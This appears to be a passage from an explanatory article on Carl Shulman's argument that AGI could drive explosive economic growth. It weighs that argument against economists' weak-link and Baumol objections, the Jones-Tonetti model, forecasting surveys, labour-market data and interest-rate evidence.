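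Countries would start with very different shares of the resources. Singapore has around 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Canada and Australia have only a few. Shulman argues that most of the Earth's sunlight falls on oceans that no state owns, and that governments could divide rights to release heat according to population. That would require an international agreement, which countries with a head start might not want.

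Redistribution would be affordable in Shulman's scenario, but whether it happens depends on who holds power once people can no longer rely on wages. Governments now need their citizens as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and police. Shulman thinks voters in a democracy would easily win a share of the new wealth, but he accepts that a dictatorship with automated industry and security forces could stop providing for its people, or treat them much worse. He contrasts Norway and Alaska, which share their oil revenue fairly widely, with countries where a small elite steals it. Emigration might protect some people if other countries let them in.

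### Evidence up to late 2026

AI has improved very quickly at complete pieces of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while GPT-6 Astra had scored about 21%. The index covers only work that people can do remotely and does not measure pay.

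The effect on jobs is much smaller. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees through payroll records up to June 2026. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

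It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 9. A national survey shows a gap of 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

Pay has hardly changed in response to generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in real base pay between jobs more and less exposed to it. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay rose slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but starting pay for young recruits showed no clear pattern. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers may be slow to change salaries. The labour share is an even less reliable early signal, because in the United States it had been falling slowly since about 2000,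 long before generative AI.

Steady wages under partial automation are compatible with either future. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do more than 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Average wages could therefore look healthy until shortly before a collapse. Wages in the first occupations where AI can do every task should be more informative. Restrepo's model implies that they will drop to the cost of the computing that could replace the workers, even while average wages are still rising.

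## Why most economists expect much slower growth

Many economists who expect slow growth accept that AI will keep improving quickly. Their main objection is that some work will stay scarce because machines cannot do it, the law reserves it for people, or customers prefer a person. This scarcity would limit the rest of the economy. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he considers such arguments the biggest objection to his view.

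### The Baumol effect and weak links

The Baumol effect is the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy as other goods become cheap. Farming once made up most of the economy, but machinery made food so cheap that farming is now a very small part of it, and doubling farm productivity again would add little to total output. Health care and education have improved more slowly and take a growing share of spending. If AI transformed half of the economy, growth would come to depend on the other half.

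Economists call a task that holds back everything else a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have saved it.

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose the output of some tasks becomes unlimited while the output of all other tasks stays fixed. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, total output is then multiplied by

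(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of income that the unlimited tasks earned beforehand. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below one, every task is essential.

| Share of income (s) | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% more | 0.9% more | 0.5% more |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
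| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7 times | 3 times |

The top row is the example Jones uses in talks (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinite software would make Americans only about 2% richer. In another of his examples, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, the formula's result at σ = 0.2.

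Shulman's reply applies the same arithmetic to a case where AI cannot help with 1% of the economy and everything else grows a thousandfold or more. He argues that by the time that 1% has become 99% of spending, people must be consuming at least a hundred times as much as before. At σ = 0.5, the formula supports this claim. Jones's 2% and Shulman's hundredfold can both be right, because Jones and Shulman make different assumptions about how much work AI cannot do.

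However, Shulman's "at least" depends on σ. If σ is 0.2, the 1% of the economy that AI doesn't cover takes 99% of spending once the rest has grown tenfold, and total output has only tripled. Further growth in the rest of the economy then adds almost nothing to output. To raise output tenfold, AI would have to cover 99.99% of the economy. A tripling could still be explosive for a while, since it means growth of about 33% a year if it takes four years, but only 3.9% if it takes thirty.

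Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite estimates of between 0.3 and 0.7 for how easily machines can replace workers in general, and argue that σ must be lower still. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. When σ is below one, prices fall faster than use grows, so the share of income shrinks.

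These estimates are more convincing for the steps in making one product than for the economy as a whole. A carmaker cannot replace missing brakes with more paint, but households can change what they buy. Shulman's extreme example is the original *Mona Lisa*, which no machine can duplicate. It would limit growth only if people preferred an hour of looking at it to a palace and a private film industry.

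The formula also leaves out what happens to the people AI replaces. If they moved into the remaining 1% of work and did it as well as the people already there, there could be a hundred times as many people doing it, and total output would rise by a further factor of 100 whatever the value of σ. Many people could train for care work, so moving workers would ease that bottleneck, but it would not increase the supply of land.

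Shulman refers sceptics to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that quantifies economists' common objections. He says these objections stop output from rising by orders of magnitude only if they are given rather implausible values. But according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, even if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

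### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how quickly weak links disappear. No official statistics show which tasks machines have taken over, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in American business and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

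The two economists then built a model with a feedback loop, in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran it forward from two starting points, in a version dated 29 March 2026:

- **Past patterns continue.** Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend.
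- **The whole economy automates like the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which in practice means that growth continues until it meets a limit the model leaves out, such as energy.

The fast case has since become faster, with growth reaching 13% in Jones's slides from May 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says growth reaches that rate in 2040.

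In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links delay explosive growth but prevent it only if some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If past patterns continue, the paths with and without such tasks look the same for about 75 years, so economists can't tell from current growth figures which path the economy is on.

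The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was half as fast as estimated, machines' 3.6-point advantage shrinks to a minimum of 0.1 points. The computer-industry case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticised an earlier version of the model, and most of the criticism still applies. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks together, but companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. The model has no separate stock of AI ideas, so AI cannot specifically speed up its own development. Investors also cannot build up a stock of digital workers, which is the first step in Shulman's argument. Coey also doubts that decades of old data can reflect what people have learned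 about AI in the past three to five years, though the computer-industry case partly answers this doubt. Coey admits that suggesting extensions to the model is much easier than building them.

Jones and Tonetti name some work that people may still be doing for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Rewiring buildings matters for expanding industry, but robots, mines and power stations could multiply without any progress in childcare. GDP would still grow more slowly than industry if people spent most of their money on childcare and similar services.

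### Work that takes a fixed amount of time

Shulman accepts that the time some processes take could limit growth. Nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and more machines may not make a crystal grow or metal cool any faster. Such delays can go unnoticed until growth is fast enough for them to matter. The pace of human reproduction did not hold back the economy when technology took a thousand years to double output, but it does when technology could double output in twenty years.

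If a tenth of a project's time is spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, AI can make the project at most ten times faster. Wiblin thought scientific experiments were the most plausible example of such a delay. Shulman replied that laboratories can run many chemistry and materials experiments at once, around the clock, and can replace some with simulations. He cited AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He granted that nobody can hurry an 80-year study of how the brain develops, but said he had not found a delay that would stop fast growth, and he invited suggestions.

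Slow experiments would hold back innovation more than the duplication of existing technology, but Shulman's shortest doubling times depend on better solar panels and robots, which engineers would have to test. Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to science in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, arguing that the gains from AI depend on how many research tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

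### Do economists assume weaker AI?

Shulman thinks many economists reject explosive growth because they picture AI weaker than AGI. They say that even with brilliant AI researchers, a company would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. But people do those jobs, so AGI could do them too. Shulman says several capable economists raised such objections with him, and some changed their views considerably once they considered AI that could do everything. Others told him that such AI was too far from current technology to be interesting.

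Shulman thinks economists are quick to dismiss the idea of machines that can do every task, partly because they have spent generations explaining to students and the public that machines destroy some jobs and free people for others. That explanation was correct as long as machines could do only some tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts that 69 economists made between October 2025 and February 2026. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a human. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. The table shows their median forecasts of annual US growth for 2045–2049.

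| Group | All scenarios considered | If AI progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1–7% |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1–7% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The assumption of very capable AI thus raised the economists' median forecast by one percentage point. Even the top of the AI experts' range is less than a third of the threshold for explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about how capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Shulman's diagnosis, which is that economists would agree with him if someone described the technology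 clearly.

A subtler version could still be true, because the scenario covers most human tasks but not quite all, and the last few percent matter enormously in the weak-link formula. The survey also included a reminder that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. Some economists wrote that growth would suffer if large numbers of people left the workforce, which makes sense only if output still depends on human labour. The median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even after rapid progress, with 57% of the labour force in care and service jobs. These forecasts could reflect careful reasoning about the Baumol effect, or difficulty imagining an economy that does not need workers.

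The sample has limits too. The researchers invited almost 4,900 experts, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group they had selected for being well known.

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Wiblin suggested that adoption is slow because human managers have to work out how to use each new technology, and that it could speed up suddenly once AI can manage companies. Shulman agreed, and he expects competition to push firms into letting AI make decisions, since management is expensive and good decisions are very profitable. But factories and power lines would still take time to build, and many of the economists cited those constraints.

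### Regulation and public opposition

Rules can create weak links even where AI could do the work. If the law reserved work worth 10% of income for people, and the output of that work stayed fixed, total output could rise at most tenfold with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. That would still allow nearly nine years of 30% annual growth. Shulman expects such rules to become formalities, with people approving decisions that AI has prepared, much as chief executives now sign documents their staff have written.

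Bans on building could also slow growth. Nuclear power is much safer than fossil fuels, but safety rules made it too expensive in most countries, and Germany and Japan turned against it after the Fukushima accident. Shulman expects AI to be harder to hold back, because one permissive country could start the boom and the others would lose far more by refusing AI than by refusing nuclear power. He adds that cheap AI lawyers would help builders get through the paperwork.

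Legal limits on building could still slow the start of a boom. Shulman acknowledges that such limits have pushed the price of housing in New York and San Francisco to several times what it costs to build. Developers in his scenario could offer residents far more than a housing developer can, but they would need permission for the first large projects before the boom had produced that wealth. Voters would already see the drawbacks, while the benefits would only have been promised.

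### Why growth is not already faster

Recent US figures show no sign of explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by about 1%. Labour productivity growth has averaged 1.6% a year since 2007, down from 2.3% between 1947 and 2007, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, an American technology think tank.

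Karger and colleagues conclude from the research so far that any effect of AI on the whole economy is still hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations. The International Center for Law & Economics notes in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) that official figures may miss some benefits, such as better writing or time saved. But unmeasured gains would have to be enormous to hide growth of 30% a year.

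The weak-link formula supports Shulman's view that growth is still slow because computers do too few kinds of work. If computers earn 3% of income, even unlimited computing adds only about 3% to output at σ = 0.5. Wiblin asked whether growth should at least pick up once AI can do half of all tasks. The formula implies that unlimited output in half the economy, spread over 20 years, would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth at σ = 0.5 and 0.9 points at σ = 0.2. The largest gains come when AI takes over the last few tasks. Both Shulman and his critics would therefore expect slow growth today, so it does little to settle the argument.

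Long-term interest rates are more informative because they depend on what investors expect. In an explosive boom, companies would compete to borrow money to buy very profitable machines, and people who expected to be much richer would see less need to save. Both would push interest rates up. Suppose interest rates after inflation are 2% in normal times and 30% in a boom. If investors were certain that a boom would begin in five years, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 15% a year above inflation. If they saw a 50% chance, it would have to pay about 6.5%, and if they saw a 10% chance, about 2.7%.

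Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% above inflation in 2025, so investors seemed to think a boom by the early 2030s was unlikely. This is weaker evidence against Shulman, because he gave the transition 20 years to begin. Investors may also simply share the economists' assumptions.
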